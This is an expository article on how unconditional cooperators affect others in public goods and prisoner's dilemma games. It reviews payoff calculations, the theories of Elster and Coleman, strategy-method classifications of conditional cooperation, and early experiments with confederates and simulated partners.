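# Unconditional cooperators in public goods and prisoner's dilemma games: how they change what others do

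## What is an unconditional cooperator, and why should one change anything?

An unconditional cooperator is a player who cooperates in every round of a game, whatever the other players do. Economists, psychologists and biologists study such players in social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, everyone in a group does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each member does best by not cooperating while the others do. Most of the research uses one of two games. In a public goods game, group members decide how much to put into a common fund, and someone who puts in nothing but still shares the proceeds is called a free rider. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

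Researchers mostly want to know how an unconditional cooperator affects the rest of the group. Others might follow the cooperator's example, or they might simply take advantage of the cooperator's contributions. *Suckers or Saviors?* (2008), by the management scholars Weber and Murnighan, refers to both possibilities in its title and notes that decades of work on the prisoner's dilemma had favoured "suckers". Standard game theory gives a third answer, that an unconditional cooperator makes the others richer without changing their behaviour.

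### The public goods game

Each of n players receives an endowment E and chooses an amount c to put into the fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and splits it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Every unit in the fund therefore pays each player the same amount m, which economists call the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. A player's payoff for the round is

payoff = E − c + m × (sum of all contributions)

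The game is a dilemma when m lies between 1/n and 1, because each unit contributed then returns less than one unit to the giver but more than one unit to the group.

Take four players, an endowment of 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, values that many experiments use. A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player and nothing to anyone else. In the fund it is worth 0.4 to each of the four, or 1.6 in all. The giver loses 0.6 on every token, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. Nothing in this calculation mentions what the others have contributed, and that is the whole difficulty. For a player who considers giving either everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

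| Total from the other three | Payoff from keeping all 20 | Payoff from giving all 20 | Cost of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| 40 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 60 | 44 | 32 | 12 |

If one of the other three is an unconditional cooperator, an ordinary player (one who is free to change behaviour) can be sure that the others' total will be at least 20, so the top row no longer applies. The ordinary player is 8 tokens better off than before. Giving still leaves the player 12 tokens worse off than keeping everything in each remaining row, so keeping everything is still the best move. The free rider in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* concludes that "either way, I am better off not contributing". That conclusion holds only where no single contribution decides whether the good is provided, as is the case in the linear game.

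By the same formula, everyone draws the same amount from the fund, so whoever gives most finishes the round with least. An unconditional cooperator can therefore never come out ahead of the rest of the group. A lone contributor among three free riders ends with 8 tokens while they have 28 each. The contributor would have had 20 if nobody had given anything, and gets back to 20 only if the other three put in 30 tokens between them. Whether steady giving is a pure gift or closer to an investment depends on how the others respond.

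### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. If these are 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who is certain that the partner will cooperate therefore still earns more by defecting. With these numbers, that certainty even strengthens the incentive to defect, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

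The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, treats the public goods game as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, because players in both games rank the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: free riding alone, universal cooperation, universal defection, and being the only one to cooperate. In the example with four players, the payoffs are 44, 32, 20 and 8, respectively.

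Both calculations assume that people are rational and care only about their own payoffs. If everyone in a one-shot game is like that, and everyone knows it, no one will cooperate. Elster calls this a logical truth, not an empirical claim, and real players do not all behave this way. He reports that in anonymous experiments people begin by contributing 40 to 60 percent of their endowments on average, and that this falls to about 10 percent over the rounds.

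### How an effect could arise anyway

If an unconditional cooperator leaves the best move unchanged, any influence on others has to come through something the one-shot calculation leaves out. One candidate is reciprocity. Many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more or when they expect them to. Such people are willing to give up the 12 tokens if the rest of the group cooperates, and a steady contributor is evidence about what kind of group they are in. Weber and Murnighan propose that in a group of three or more, where it is hard to tell what the others intend, one person who always contributes sends an unusually clear signal that cooperation is the norm. They expect the signal to matter most to people who lean towards cooperating but fear exploitation. The mechanism works only if the group includes such people and they notice the steady contributor.

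A selfish player may also cooperate now to secure cooperation in future rounds, but only if that future cooperation depends on what the player does now. A partner who is certain to cooperate regardless gives the player no such reason. Repetition can therefore encourage cooperation only indirectly, through third players who react to what they see, or through doubt about whether the steady cooperator would keep cooperating no matter what.

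People often copy those around them without working out whether it benefits them. Masuda models this in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*. In the model, defection remains the only Nash equilibrium among ordinary players (a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy). Cooperation still spreads because players sometimes imitate others who earn less.

Finally, the payoffs may not be linear, in which case one person's contribution can change what the next one is worth. Centola (2013) recounts the best-known version, due to the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, in which early contributions to a collective cause increase the incentive for later ones and set off a bandwagon. Early contributions can also reduce the incentive for later ones, and two of Elster's examples illustrate the two effects. On a littered beach, removing the last bottle improves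 the view more than removing the one before it, so a neighbour who always picks up litter gives others more reason to finish the job. With a pothole in a middle-class district, the first telephone call to city hall might make the chance of a repair 0.4, the second raise it to 0.7 and the third to 0.8. If one resident always calls, the next caller adds 0.3 instead of 0.4 and so has less reason to call.

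When a public good is provided only if a set number of people contribute, unconditional cooperators can either strengthen or weaken others' reason to contribute. Suppose a group needs two contributors. If one member contributes unconditionally, one more volunteer can secure the good, whereas a lone volunteer's effort would otherwise be wasted. If two members contribute unconditionally, the good is already secured and further volunteers add nothing.

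### Elster's snowball and Coleman's zealots

The modern claim that a few unconditional cooperators could move everyone else goes back to Elster's article "Rationality, Morality, and Collective Action" (*Ethics*, 1985). In the passage that Weber and Murnighan quote, unconditional cooperators act "for the sake of duty or for the pleasure of participation". Elster suggests that conditional cooperators may come forward only if unconditional cooperators are present, and may in turn raise participation enough that others join because they would be ashamed to free ride. Elster calls those who act from duty Kantians, after Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles that everyone could follow. A citizen who votes because of the thought "what if everybody abstained?" reasons this way. In another 1985 article, Elster went further, writing that "a hard core of unconditional cooperators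 is vital for the survival of societies".

Elster's later book gives a more careful version. It considers a protest movement in which the first participants run high risks and achieve little, or even provoke a crackdown that hurts everyone. People who care about the average benefit will not join at that stage, since their joining would lower it. Some people who disregard what they themselves stand to lose may start anyway. If there are too few of them, the movement needs unconditional cooperators, who act regardless of the consequences and of how many others are already taking part. Elster describes them as Kantians, saints, heroes, fanatics or the slightly mad. Once they have made the movement large enough for an extra participant to do some good, people who care about the average benefit join. People who think it unfair to stand by while others take risks join next, as do those whom the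 participants can shame into it. Elster mentions the crowds that grew from week to week in Leipzig in 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell.

This is much weaker than "vital". Unconditional cooperators are needed at the start only if there are too few other first movers, and if there are too few first movers of any kind, the snowball never forms. Elster offers the scheme as a framework for explanations, not as an explanation. Its first stage also has no counterpart in the linear public goods game. Every token in that game returns 1.6 to the group from the start, so a player who cared about the average benefit would give at once, without needing anyone to go first. The laboratory game can test the later part of the snowball, mainly the role of fairness, since anonymity greatly weakens shame.

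Kantian morality does not always produce unconditional behaviour either. *Norms and norm change* (Alger, 2025) models people who have Kantian concerns but also care about their own material interests and about sacrificing more or less than others do. Each person has a personal threshold and cooperates only if enough others do too.

In "Free Riders and Zealots" (1988), the American sociologist James Coleman observed that people throw themselves into a common effort in many situations where free riders ought to abound. He contrasted this with the conventional view that self-interested people who want the same outcome will fail to bring it about unless they organise. Masuda cites the article for two such situations, military service and team sports. Coleman's explanation was social networks. Each member of a team gains from a teammate's effort and so has a reason to reward it, and praise is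 easy to give. Where the beneficiaries know one another, their rewards can add up to enough to outweigh the burden of the effort. *Testing Coleman’s Social-Norm Enforcement Mechanism* (Piskorski and Gorbatâi, 2017) summarises a similar argument from his theory of norms, that people in a dense network can reward those who punish violators, so punishment becomes more frequent and violations rarer.

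In Coleman's account, then, the group's approval produces the zeal, and a zealot whose teammates fell silent might well stop. Elster's Kantian, by contrast, acts first and the group responds. Evolutionary modellers use Coleman's word more strictly, for an unconditional cooperator who never changes strategy and whom others can copy. Masuda took the idea largely from models of voting, in which a few voters who never change their minds can draw a whole population to their opinion.

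### Unconditional, or not yet betrayed

Many conditional strategies look unconditional until someone defects. A player who follows the grim trigger strategy cooperates as long as everybody else does, but defects forever after a single defection. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, also cooperates without interruption when it meets a cooperator. A group of four grim-trigger players and a group of four unconditional cooperators would leave identical records, with everyone contributing 20 tokens in every round. Only a defection can reveal the difference between them, because a selfish player can exploit an unconditional cooperator indefinitely but a grim-trigger player only once.

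Weber and Murnighan define "consistent contributors" as people who contribute regardless of others' choices, and say that these people are not reciprocators. But they can observe only that someone contributed in every round. In one set of 35 four-person groups, each playing six rounds, they found twelve such people in nine groups. Three of the twelve were in the same group, so each of them saw at least two of the other three members contribute every time, which would have kept many conditional cooperators contributing as well.

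### Four ways to study them

Weber and Murnighan searched existing data, which has the advantage that nobody staged the behaviour. The data came from an experiment by Joep Sonnemans, Arthur Schram and Theo Offerman, in which each player could keep $0.60 or spend it on a marker that paid $0.40 to each of the four group members. The weakness of this method is that cause and effect are hard to tell apart. If groups with a steady contributor give more, the contributor may have encouraged the others, or a generous group may have kept a wavering contributor steady.

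Random assignment removes that ambiguity. In their third study, Weber and Murnighan used it to control which groups had a consistent contributor. One traditional way to do this is to plant a confederate, a person who poses as a participant but follows the experimenter's instructions. The confederate is unconditional because they are told to cooperate whatever the others do. This method requires deception, which many experimental economists refuse to use, and participants who suspect a plant may behave differently.

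A computer program can play the same part with perfect consistency and in any number of groups at once, but what participants believe about it matters. If they think the program is a person, the experimenter has deceived them, just as with a confederate. If they know it is a program, its contributions cost nobody any money and don't show what other people consider proper, so it may not be able to influence participants through reciprocity.

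Theorists can also add unconditional cooperators to a model by assumption, then vary their number and the rules by which others learn. Masuda does not try to explain where his zealots come from, and remarks that evolution within the model would never produce them. He suggests that they may have no interest in material payoffs, or that they may value the outcomes differently, so that cooperating is no sacrifice for them and the game is not a dilemma. The mathematics is the same either way. It shows what would happen if such players existed and others copied them by the rule he specifies, but experiments are needed to test whether people do copy in that way.

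## How many people cooperate whatever others do?

Experimenters who test directly for unconditional cooperation find very little of it. People who give steadily may do so only because their partners also give, so experimenters have to find out what each person would have done if their partners had given less, or nothing.

### The strategy method

One solution is to have participants commit in advance to a response to every possible situation. Economists call this the strategy method and credit it to a 1967 paper by Reinhard Selten. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, adapted it to a public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. The 44 participants were Zurich undergraduates from fields other than economics, and they knew they would play only once.

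All 44 correctly answered ten questions about how the payoffs worked. Each then made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen. One was an ordinary contribution, a single number between 0 and 20. The other was a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount that the other three might give, and in each row the participant wrote what they would give in that case. (Fischbacher and colleagues call the single number the "unconditional contribution", but it has nothing to do with unconditional cooperation. It is just what a person gives without information about the others.)

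Either decision could count for real money. A four-sided die selected one member of each group, whose table determined their contribution, while the other three gave their single numbers. If those three numbers were 4, 6 and 8, the average was 6, so the selected member gave whatever they had written in the row for 6. If that was 5, the fund received 23 tokens. Any row could determine the contribution, so participants had a reason to take them all seriously. There were no later rounds, so nobody could gain a reputation by promising to match the others.

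A free rider writes 0 in all 21 rows, a conditional cooperator writes larger numbers as the others' average rises, and a full unconditional cooperator would write 20 in every row, which nobody did. Fischbacher and colleagues classified 22 people as conditional cooperators and 13 as free riders. Another six had hump-shaped tables: they roughly matched the others up to an average of about 10 tokens and gave less and less beyond that. Two people's tables had no clear pattern. The last person wrote 1 token, a twentieth of the endowment, in every row, and was the only one who gave anything regardless of what the others gave.

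The conditional cooperators were not especially generous either. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and about 12 percent of their table entries were higher than what the others gave. Even the people with 21 zeros in their tables gave 2 tokens on average when asked for a single contribution, so the single contributions alone would have given a misleading picture of the types.

A sample of 44 can easily miss a rare type. If one person in twenty were a full unconditional cooperator, a sample of this size would contain none about one time in ten. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, largely removed that worry by pooling 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations. They found the same order as in Zurich, with conditional cooperation the most common pattern, free riding frequent, and unconditional cooperation above the minimum "very rare".

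### Why the count depends on the classification rule

Thöni and Volk also found that the replications did not all define the types the same way. This matters because few people's tables fit a type exactly. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) describe their 2019 reanalysis of six earlier studies, in which 551 participants produced 397 different tables. Zeros throughout and exact matching were the only tables that were at all common, so no more than a handful of the 551 can have written 20 in every row. Most of the other tables belonged to one person each, so the researcher has to decide which are similar enough to share a label.

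The 2001 rule classifies people mainly by whether their entries rise or fall as the others' average rises. A person is a free rider only if every entry is zero, and a conditional cooperator if the entries rise with the others' average strongly enough to pass a test of rank correlation. The researchers pick out hump-shaped tables by eye and put everything else in a residual group. The rule has no category for unconditional cooperators, so someone who wrote 20 throughout would be in the residual group with people who filled in the table at random.

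The 2019 rule asks about distance. It uses five model tables: giving nothing, giving half of what the others give, matching them, always giving everything, and always giving half the endowment. For each participant the researcher adds up the gaps, in tokens, between the 21 entries and each model table, and assigns the person to the nearest one. Some invented tables show how far the two rules can diverge:

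| Contribution table | 2001 rule (direction) | 2019 rule (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in every row | Residual group | Gives nothing |
| Matches up to 10, then falls back to 0 | Hump-shaped | Gives half of what others give |
| 15 if others average below 10, otherwise 20 | Conditional cooperator | Always gives everything |
| 20 in every row | Residual group | Always gives everything |

The person who gives 15 or 20 tokens responds to the others, so the 2001 rule counts them as a conditional cooperator. But the contributions in their table differ from giving everything by only 50 tokens in total, and from exactly matching the others by 160, so the 2019 rule classifies them as an unconditional high contributor. Both labels are defensible, because the person reacts to the others but gives at least 15 tokens even when the others give nothing.

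The reported shares of conditional cooperators measure different things. In the 2019 reanalysis, 38.8 percent were strong conditional cooperators, who match others almost one for one. The Zurich figure of 50 percent also includes people whose contributions rise much more slowly, whom the 2019 reanalysis puts in a separate, weaker type. In Fallucchi and colleagues' 2022 experiment, only about a quarter of participants were strong conditional cooperators.

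Types also depend on the payoffs. The 2022 experiment added three games in which even a selfish player would contribute something (7 of the 20 tokens in one of them). Most strong conditional cooperators still matched others in these games, except when others contributed so little that giving more would have benefited everyone, themselves included. This is evidence against the suspicion that people match only because they misunderstand the game. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports larger shifts in games where one player moves first and the other responds. Most second movers changed strategy between games, and conditional cooperation was more common when defecting gained them less and hurt the first mover more. So someone who gives everything whatever others do when the MPCR is 0.4 might not do so when it is 0.3.

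### Cooperating while expecting defection

Another way to look for unconditional cooperation is to ask players what they expect their partner to do. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, did this with 162 students at a Spanish university. The students played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Each player earned 20 euros if both cooperated and 10 if both defected; if only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator nothing. They then played three repeated games of ten rounds, each with a fixed partner and a tenth of the stakes. Before every choice, they predicted what their partner would do, and could earn up to two euros extra for their predictions. The researchers counted cooperation as unconditional when the student expected the partner to defect.

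They had also measured altruism beforehand by letting each student share 10 euros with a stranger. In the one-shot games, the less altruistic half chose unconditional cooperation in 1.5 percent of their decisions, and the more altruistic half in 2.8 percent. In the repeated games, the share was under 6 percent for both. Cooperating with an expected defector in the one-shot game means giving up 10 euros so that the partner gets 18 more. Unsurprisingly, few were willing to do this, since even the more altruistic students had shared only about 4 of their 10 euros on average, and nobody had given away all 10.

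These shares of decisions do not translate directly into shares of people. The measure misses unconditional cooperators who expect their partner to cooperate. It also counts students in repeated games who cooperate after a defection, though they may be trying to coax the partner back.

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues sorted the students into four groups by altruism and reasoning ability. In three of the groups, cooperation fell to zero in at least one of the ten one-shot games, so all 120 students in those groups defected at least once and none of them was an unconditional cooperator. Among the 42 students with high altruism and low reasoning scores, each game had at least one cooperator, but it may not have been the same person each time.

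### 69 percent of the world

These low figures seem to conflict with the results of a much larger experiment. *Homo cooperans*, a paper in *Science* by Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk, covers more than 100,000 people in representative samples from 125 countries. According to the University of Bonn's summary, *Most people cooperate* (2026), 69 percent of participants worldwide cooperated with a stranger from their own country.

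In *Replication instructions for Homo cooperans* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026), each respondent chose once between taking $100 and taking $70 in the hope of triggering a $400 donation to fight global warming. The donation went ahead only if the other person also chose $70. A single choice cannot show whether someone would have cooperated with a partner they knew to be a defector, or would cooperate again after meeting one. The 69 percent who chose $70 may include some unconditional cooperators, but they also include everyone who cooperated because they thought the other person would. Because the 31 percent who took the $100 were not cooperating unconditionally, 69 percent is an upper limit on the share of unconditional cooperators.

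The design also gives people who care about the climate a reason to cooperate conditionally. In the linear public goods game a contribution helps the others whatever they do. Here, giving up $30 achieves nothing unless the other person does the same. Suppose someone values each donated dollar at v dollars and thinks the other person will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worthwhile if

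p × 400 × v > 30

If p is 0.47, v has to be more than about 16 cents. If p is 0.69, 11 cents is enough, and if p is zero, no value of v is high enough. A person with a constant concern for the climate and no interest in reciprocity would still cooperate with some partners and not others.

On average, people expected only 47 percent of others to cooperate, and they underestimated cooperation in their own country in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 percent cooperated, while the average guess was 47.6 percent. People who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate themselves. Telling a random group of respondents that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem raised both their expectations and their cooperation. This suggests that some people's choices depended on their beliefs about others, although the information may also have made some respondents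 care more about the climate.

People's choices were very strongly linked to what they expected others to do in Finland, and much more weakly in Egypt. The link would be weak if many people ignored what others do, but those people could be defectors rather than cooperators. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) puts Egypt's cooperation rate at 28 percent, the lowest in the study, compared with 91 to 92 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. If many Egyptians did ignore what others would do, most of them were probably unconditional defectors.

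Cooperating also cost participants little or nothing. The choice was hypothetical in eleven countries. In the other 114, the researchers drew one country at random and paid a tenth of its participants. Each choice therefore had a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting, and giving up $30 cost less than three cents on average. The answers still seem to reflect real behavior, since Andre and colleagues found that countries with higher cooperation rates also had higher rates of blood donation and COVID-19 vaccination.

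### Why steady contributors may still be conditional

Repeated games provide many more observations of each person, but these may all be observations of the same situation. If everyone in a group always gives 20 tokens, the game shows only how each player responds when the others give 20, which is the last row of the contribution table. Exact matchers, unconditional cooperators and grim-trigger players all give 20 in that situation, so their choices don't distinguish them. Such groups need not be rare, since Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, expects that conditional cooperators can keep contributions high when they know they are among other cooperators.

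A rough calculation shows that most people who contribute in every round could be conditional cooperators who happened to join cooperative groups. Suppose there are 20 unconditional cooperators, 500 conditional cooperators and 480 free riders. They play in random groups of four, and in each round give everything or nothing. The conditional cooperators start by giving and stop as soon as anyone else in their group fails to give. Each has about a 14 percent chance (0.52³) of being grouped with three others who also start by giving, so about 70 of them will contribute in every round, as will the 20 unconditional cooperators. More than three quarters of these 90 steady contributors would therefore have stopped in a worse group. If the conditional cooperators tolerate one free rider in the group, about 265 of them will contribute throughout, and unconditional cooperators will make up only 7 percent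 of the steady contributors.

Contributing steadily while others in the group hold back is stronger evidence of unconditional cooperation than contributing steadily when others do too. Most of the steady contributors Weber and Murnighan counted were in groups where others held back. But a conditional cooperator who tolerates low contributions from others could behave the same way.

Selfish players can also cooperate steadily while they can still gain from a partner's future cooperation. In the repeated games that Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues ran, cooperation held at around 40 to 60 percent until the tenth and last round, when it fell abruptly. An observer who saw only the first nine rounds would have overestimated how many students were committed to cooperating. Even cooperation in the last round is weak evidence that a player cooperates unconditionally if the partner has cooperated nine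 times in a row, since a conditional cooperator would do the same.

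## How do people treat a single partner who always cooperates?

Unconditional cooperators are hard to find, so psychologists in the 1960s used confederates, or programs that participants thought were people, to play the role. Most of these experiments also included a partner who reciprocated, and participants usually cooperated more with the reciprocating partner. By the end of the decade, unconditional cooperation had a bad reputation, which was partly deserved.

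### The early experiments

In Solomon's 1960 prisoner's dilemma experiment, a confederate always cooperated, matched the participant, or always defected. Keiffer and Deutsch report in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* that participants cooperated most with the matching confederate and liked that one best, but did not cooperate much with either of the others. Weber and Murnighan add that participants found the unconditional cooperator puzzling but still exploited that confederate.

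In Lave's 1965 experiment, which Weber and Murnighan also describe, participants whose partner followed what Lave called the "Gandhi strategy" cooperated at first. Those who realised that nothing would provoke their partner then tended to defect steadily. So they had not set out to exploit anyone. They had either hoped for a cooperative partner and later found the temptation to defect too great, or feared retaliation until they saw that none was coming.

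*The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965) used a different task, described in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (O'Grady, 1970). Two players each had to send a five-unit message through a channel that held only six units, so only one could succeed on any trial. Whoever got through could control the rest of the game. The simulated partner was a pacifist who always let the participant go first and never retaliated. When the pacifist explained this intention, some participants stopped dominating. Others continued, and thought the pacifist was trying to embarrass and deceive them.

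They were partly right, since there was no pacifist. Suspicion is hard to avoid in experiments of this kind. Real players almost never keep cooperating through repeated exploitation, so the more consistently a program does it, the less it resembles a person.

O'Grady's own experiment suggests that explaining oneself helps more generally. In it, 120 people played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a simulated partner who either responded to their choices or did not. O'Grady expected participants to see the unresponsive partner as a "cooperative martyr" and exploit that partner. Participants did cooperate less with the unresponsive partner than with the responsive one. But a note reflecting the partner's strategy raised cooperation in both cases, although O'Grady had predicted that it would make the martyr's position worse.

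### Turning the other cheek

The partner who turned the other cheek in the 1967 experiment by Morton Deutsch, Yakov Epstein, Donnah Canavan and Peter Gumpert was more generous than an unconditional cooperator, though the experiment is sometimes cited as a test of unconditional cooperation. Players could attack, threaten, defend themselves, cooperate or give the other player a gift. Deutsch (1966) explains in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* that this partner, a confederate, responded to attacks and threats by doing something that rewarded the participant, and cooperated at all other times. An ordinary unconditional cooperator lets a defector keep the gains from defecting but does not add to them, as this confederate did.

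A "nonpunitive" confederate defended against attacks without counterattacking, and otherwise reciprocated. A "deterrent" one answered any uncooperative act with a threat and any attack with a counterattack. Two others were "reformed sinners", who behaved aggressively for 15 trials, disarmed on the sixteenth, and then either turned the other cheek or played the nonpunitive strategy. Keiffer and Deutsch report that the nonpunitive strategy brought the most cooperation. Deutsch took this to mean that one should neither return hostility nor let the other person gain from it.

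The experiment tested how to win over someone who is not already cooperative. In a second report under the same title, Deutsch (1967) mentions that the team had to discard participants who cooperated so much that they never encountered the strategy meant for them. The results therefore left out the people most likely to get on well with a gentle partner. Deutsch also worried that the results had matched the team's expectations too well. The team repeated the study with an automated procedure and almost no contact between experimenter and participant, and found much the same, except that turning the other cheek after an aggressive start worked less well than before. The repeat makes it less likely that discarded participants or the experimenters' hopes produced the original finding, but it is still better evidence about rewarding attacks than about cooperating steadily.

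### Thirty rounds at ten cents

Keiffer and Deutsch's own experiment is more relevant and is reported in enough detail to help explain the averages. The participants, who came from Teachers College at Columbia University and from Actors' Equity, the actors' union, sat in separate cubicles and chose green (cooperate) or red (defect). Each player gained 10 cents if both chose green and lost 10 cents if both chose red. If they chose differently, the player who chose red gained 20 cents and the other lost 20.

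The experimenters told participants that they would meet a new person every 30 rounds for 120 rounds, but a program played 90 of the rounds. Earlier partners affected how people treated later ones, so Keiffer and Deutsch analysed only the first 30 rounds, which left just six people for each kind of partner.

Participants cooperated in an average of 17.2 of the 30 rounds with a partner who always cooperated, 21.7 with a partner who played tit-for-tat, and 8.0 with a partner who always defected. The gap of 4.5 rounds between the first two could easily be chance in this game, because its standard error, estimated from the variation between individuals, is about 4.4.

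Participants cooperated with the unconditional cooperator in about three of every five rounds, from beginning to end. Lave's slide into defection did not appear, at least within the 30 rounds played. With tit-for-tat, participants learned to cooperate, starting at 2.3 rounds in five and rising to about 4. Defecting on either partner brought an extra 10 cents at once, but defecting on tit-for-tat also cost 30 cents in the next round.

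Keiffer and Deutsch argue that constant cooperation rewards whatever a participant starts out doing. The individual scores support this. Five of the six people who played against tit-for-tat cooperated at least 19 times, and the sixth did so once. Those who played against the unconditional cooperator were more spread out, cooperating between 1 and 30 times, so their average of 17 describes hardly any of them.

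Deutsch (1966) reports a similar inertia in other prisoner's dilemma data. When the other player had just cooperated and participants expected further cooperation, those who had cooperated in the previous round did so again 77 percent of the time, but those who had defected switched to cooperation only 45 percent of the time. A partner who never reacts to the participant's choices does nothing to disrupt either habit.

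Tit-for-tat is also a demanding standard of comparison. To measure what an unconditional cooperator changes, we need to know how people treat an ordinary partner. Participants cooperated in only 11.8 of 30 rounds when Keiffer and Deutsch had them play each other in the same game, so the unconditional cooperator did rather well by comparison. However, this comparison rests on very few pairs, and two real players reduce each other's cooperation by defecting, which cannot happen with a program that always cooperates.

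Critics of these experiments often point to the small stakes. Deutsch tested whether stakes matter by having pairs play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoff matrix in different units. Players cooperated 7.7 times on average when the unit was one cent, about 6.3 times when it was five cents, ten cents or a dollar, and 9.2 times when it was an imaginary dollar. People cooperated less for real money than for imaginary money, but the amount hardly mattered from five cents up, a range that includes Keiffer and Deutsch's stakes of 10 and 20 cents. However, Deutsch's pairs were two real players, who might have been more tempted by a dollar if they had known that the other would never retaliate.

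### The same money, described differently

Early prisoner's dilemma experiments often contradicted one another, and Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, put this down to differences in technique. Keiffer and Deutsch found a dramatic instance. Besides the ordinary table of joint outcomes, they used three "decomposed" versions, an idea of Dean Pruitt's, which list what each choice gives to oneself and to the other person. Adding up the two players' choices yields exactly the same payoffs in every version. Choosing red instead of green always gains the chooser 10 cents and costs the other player 30. The average numbers of cooperative choices in 30 rounds were:

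| How the game described the choices | With an unconditional cooperator | With tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary table of joint outcomes | 17 | 22 |
| Green: other gains 10. Red: I gain 10, other loses 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Green: I lose 10, other gains 20. Red: other loses 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Green: I gain 10. Red: I gain 20, other loses 30 | 26 | 14 |

The last version reversed the usual result. Three of the six people who played with the unconditional cooperator cooperated in all 30 rounds, and the least cooperative person did so in 17. The gap of almost 13 rounds is nearly three times its standard error.

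Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that red looked greedy in this version because it meant taking 20 cents and making the other player lose 30, when one could have had 10 without hurting anybody. Most people therefore began with green, and the steady cooperator gave them no reason to stop. Anyone who tried red against tit-for-tat soon got red back, and may have concluded that greed was acceptable after all. Keiffer and Deutsch thought of this explanation afterwards and say they have no data to support it. Still, the reversal rules out any general law that people exploit a partner who always cooperates. With identical money at stake, participants cooperated with such a partner between a fifth and seven eighths of the time.

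### Differences in what people want

Researchers have also sorted participants by their "social motives", meaning the weight they give to their own and other people's outcomes. For example, a participant might choose between three ways of dividing points: 50 each, 60 for oneself and 30 for the other, or 50 for oneself and 10 for the other. Someone who wants the largest total picks the first, and psychologists call this person a cooperator. An individualist, who cares only about their own points, picks the second. A competitor, who wants to be as far ahead as possible, picks the third.

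Sattler (1988), in *Solving Social Dilemmas*, cites Kuhlman and Marshello's 1975 experiments among those showing that these motives affect play in pairs. Sattler gives more detail on a study by Liebrand, Jansen, Rijken and Shure (1986), in which participants made 16 choices in each of four sessions, each with a simulated partner who had a different, fixed motive. Cooperators adapted to whichever partner they had, while individualists carried on as before. In this study, a partner's steady cooperation therefore influenced people who were already inclined to cooperate and had little effect on the rest.

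The participants also rated each partner on 39 personality adjectives. Compared with cooperators, individualists saw a cooperative partner as weaker and an exploitative partner as stronger. Cooperators judged partners more in terms of good and bad, and thought better of the cooperative partner than individualists did. McClintock and Liebrand ran 30-round games with partners who always cooperated, always competed or played tit-for-tat. Individualists again judged partners more sharply as strong or weak, but the difference in moral judgments did not reappear.

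Many studies group individualists and competitors together as "proselfs", partly because competitors are so few, as *Wherefore art thou competitors?* points out. The two are hard to tell apart when their partner cooperates unconditionally, since both have reason to defect in every round. They would behave differently with a partner who plays tit-for-tat. In Keiffer and Deutsch's game, an individualist earns more in the long run by cooperating with tit-for-tat. A competitor who defects in the first round goes 40 cents ahead and can keep that lead only by never cooperating again. Low cooperation with a steady cooperator may therefore come from individualists, whom a reciprocating partner could win over, or from competitors, whom no partner could.

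The experimenters may have influenced participants' motives. Keiffer and Deutsch told participants to "make as much money as you can", deliberately encouraging an individualistic attitude. They avoided words like "partner" and "opponent", which might suggest cooperation or competition, but people who follow that instruction will exploit an unconditional cooperator even if they would not do so in everyday life.

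Findings on sex differences are less settled. In one of O'Grady's smaller experiments, women cooperated more with a partner who did not respond to their choices, and men cooperated more with one who did. Hartman, in *The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, gave players six alternatives instead of two. Men more often chose the one that maximised their own gain when the partner cooperated unconditionally than when the partner's cooperation depended on theirs. Women chose it more often with exploitative partners, whether or not those partners responded to the women's choices. Yet Deutsch found few differences between men and women in the automated repeat of the turn-the-other-cheek study.

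### When the partner has already cooperated

A sequential prisoner's dilemma avoids most of these difficulties. One player moves first, the other sees that move and responds, and the game ends. Experimenters don't need a confederate, and the second mover has no reason to fear retaliation or try to win future cooperation. But conditional and unconditional cooperators look the same as first movers, because they have no earlier move to react to.

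*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports on eight such games played by 106 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and 143 students at the University of Nottingham. Each participant played all eight without learning any results until the end. Under the strategy method, they chose one reply to cooperation and one to defection as second movers. Across the eight games, 38 percent of the workers' strategies were to cooperate only if the first mover did, and 12 percent were to cooperate regardless. The students' figures were 37 and 7 percent. A first mover who cooperated could therefore expect cooperation from 50 percent of the workers and 44 percent of the students. A first mover who defected could expect it from 17 percent of the workers and 10 percent of the students.

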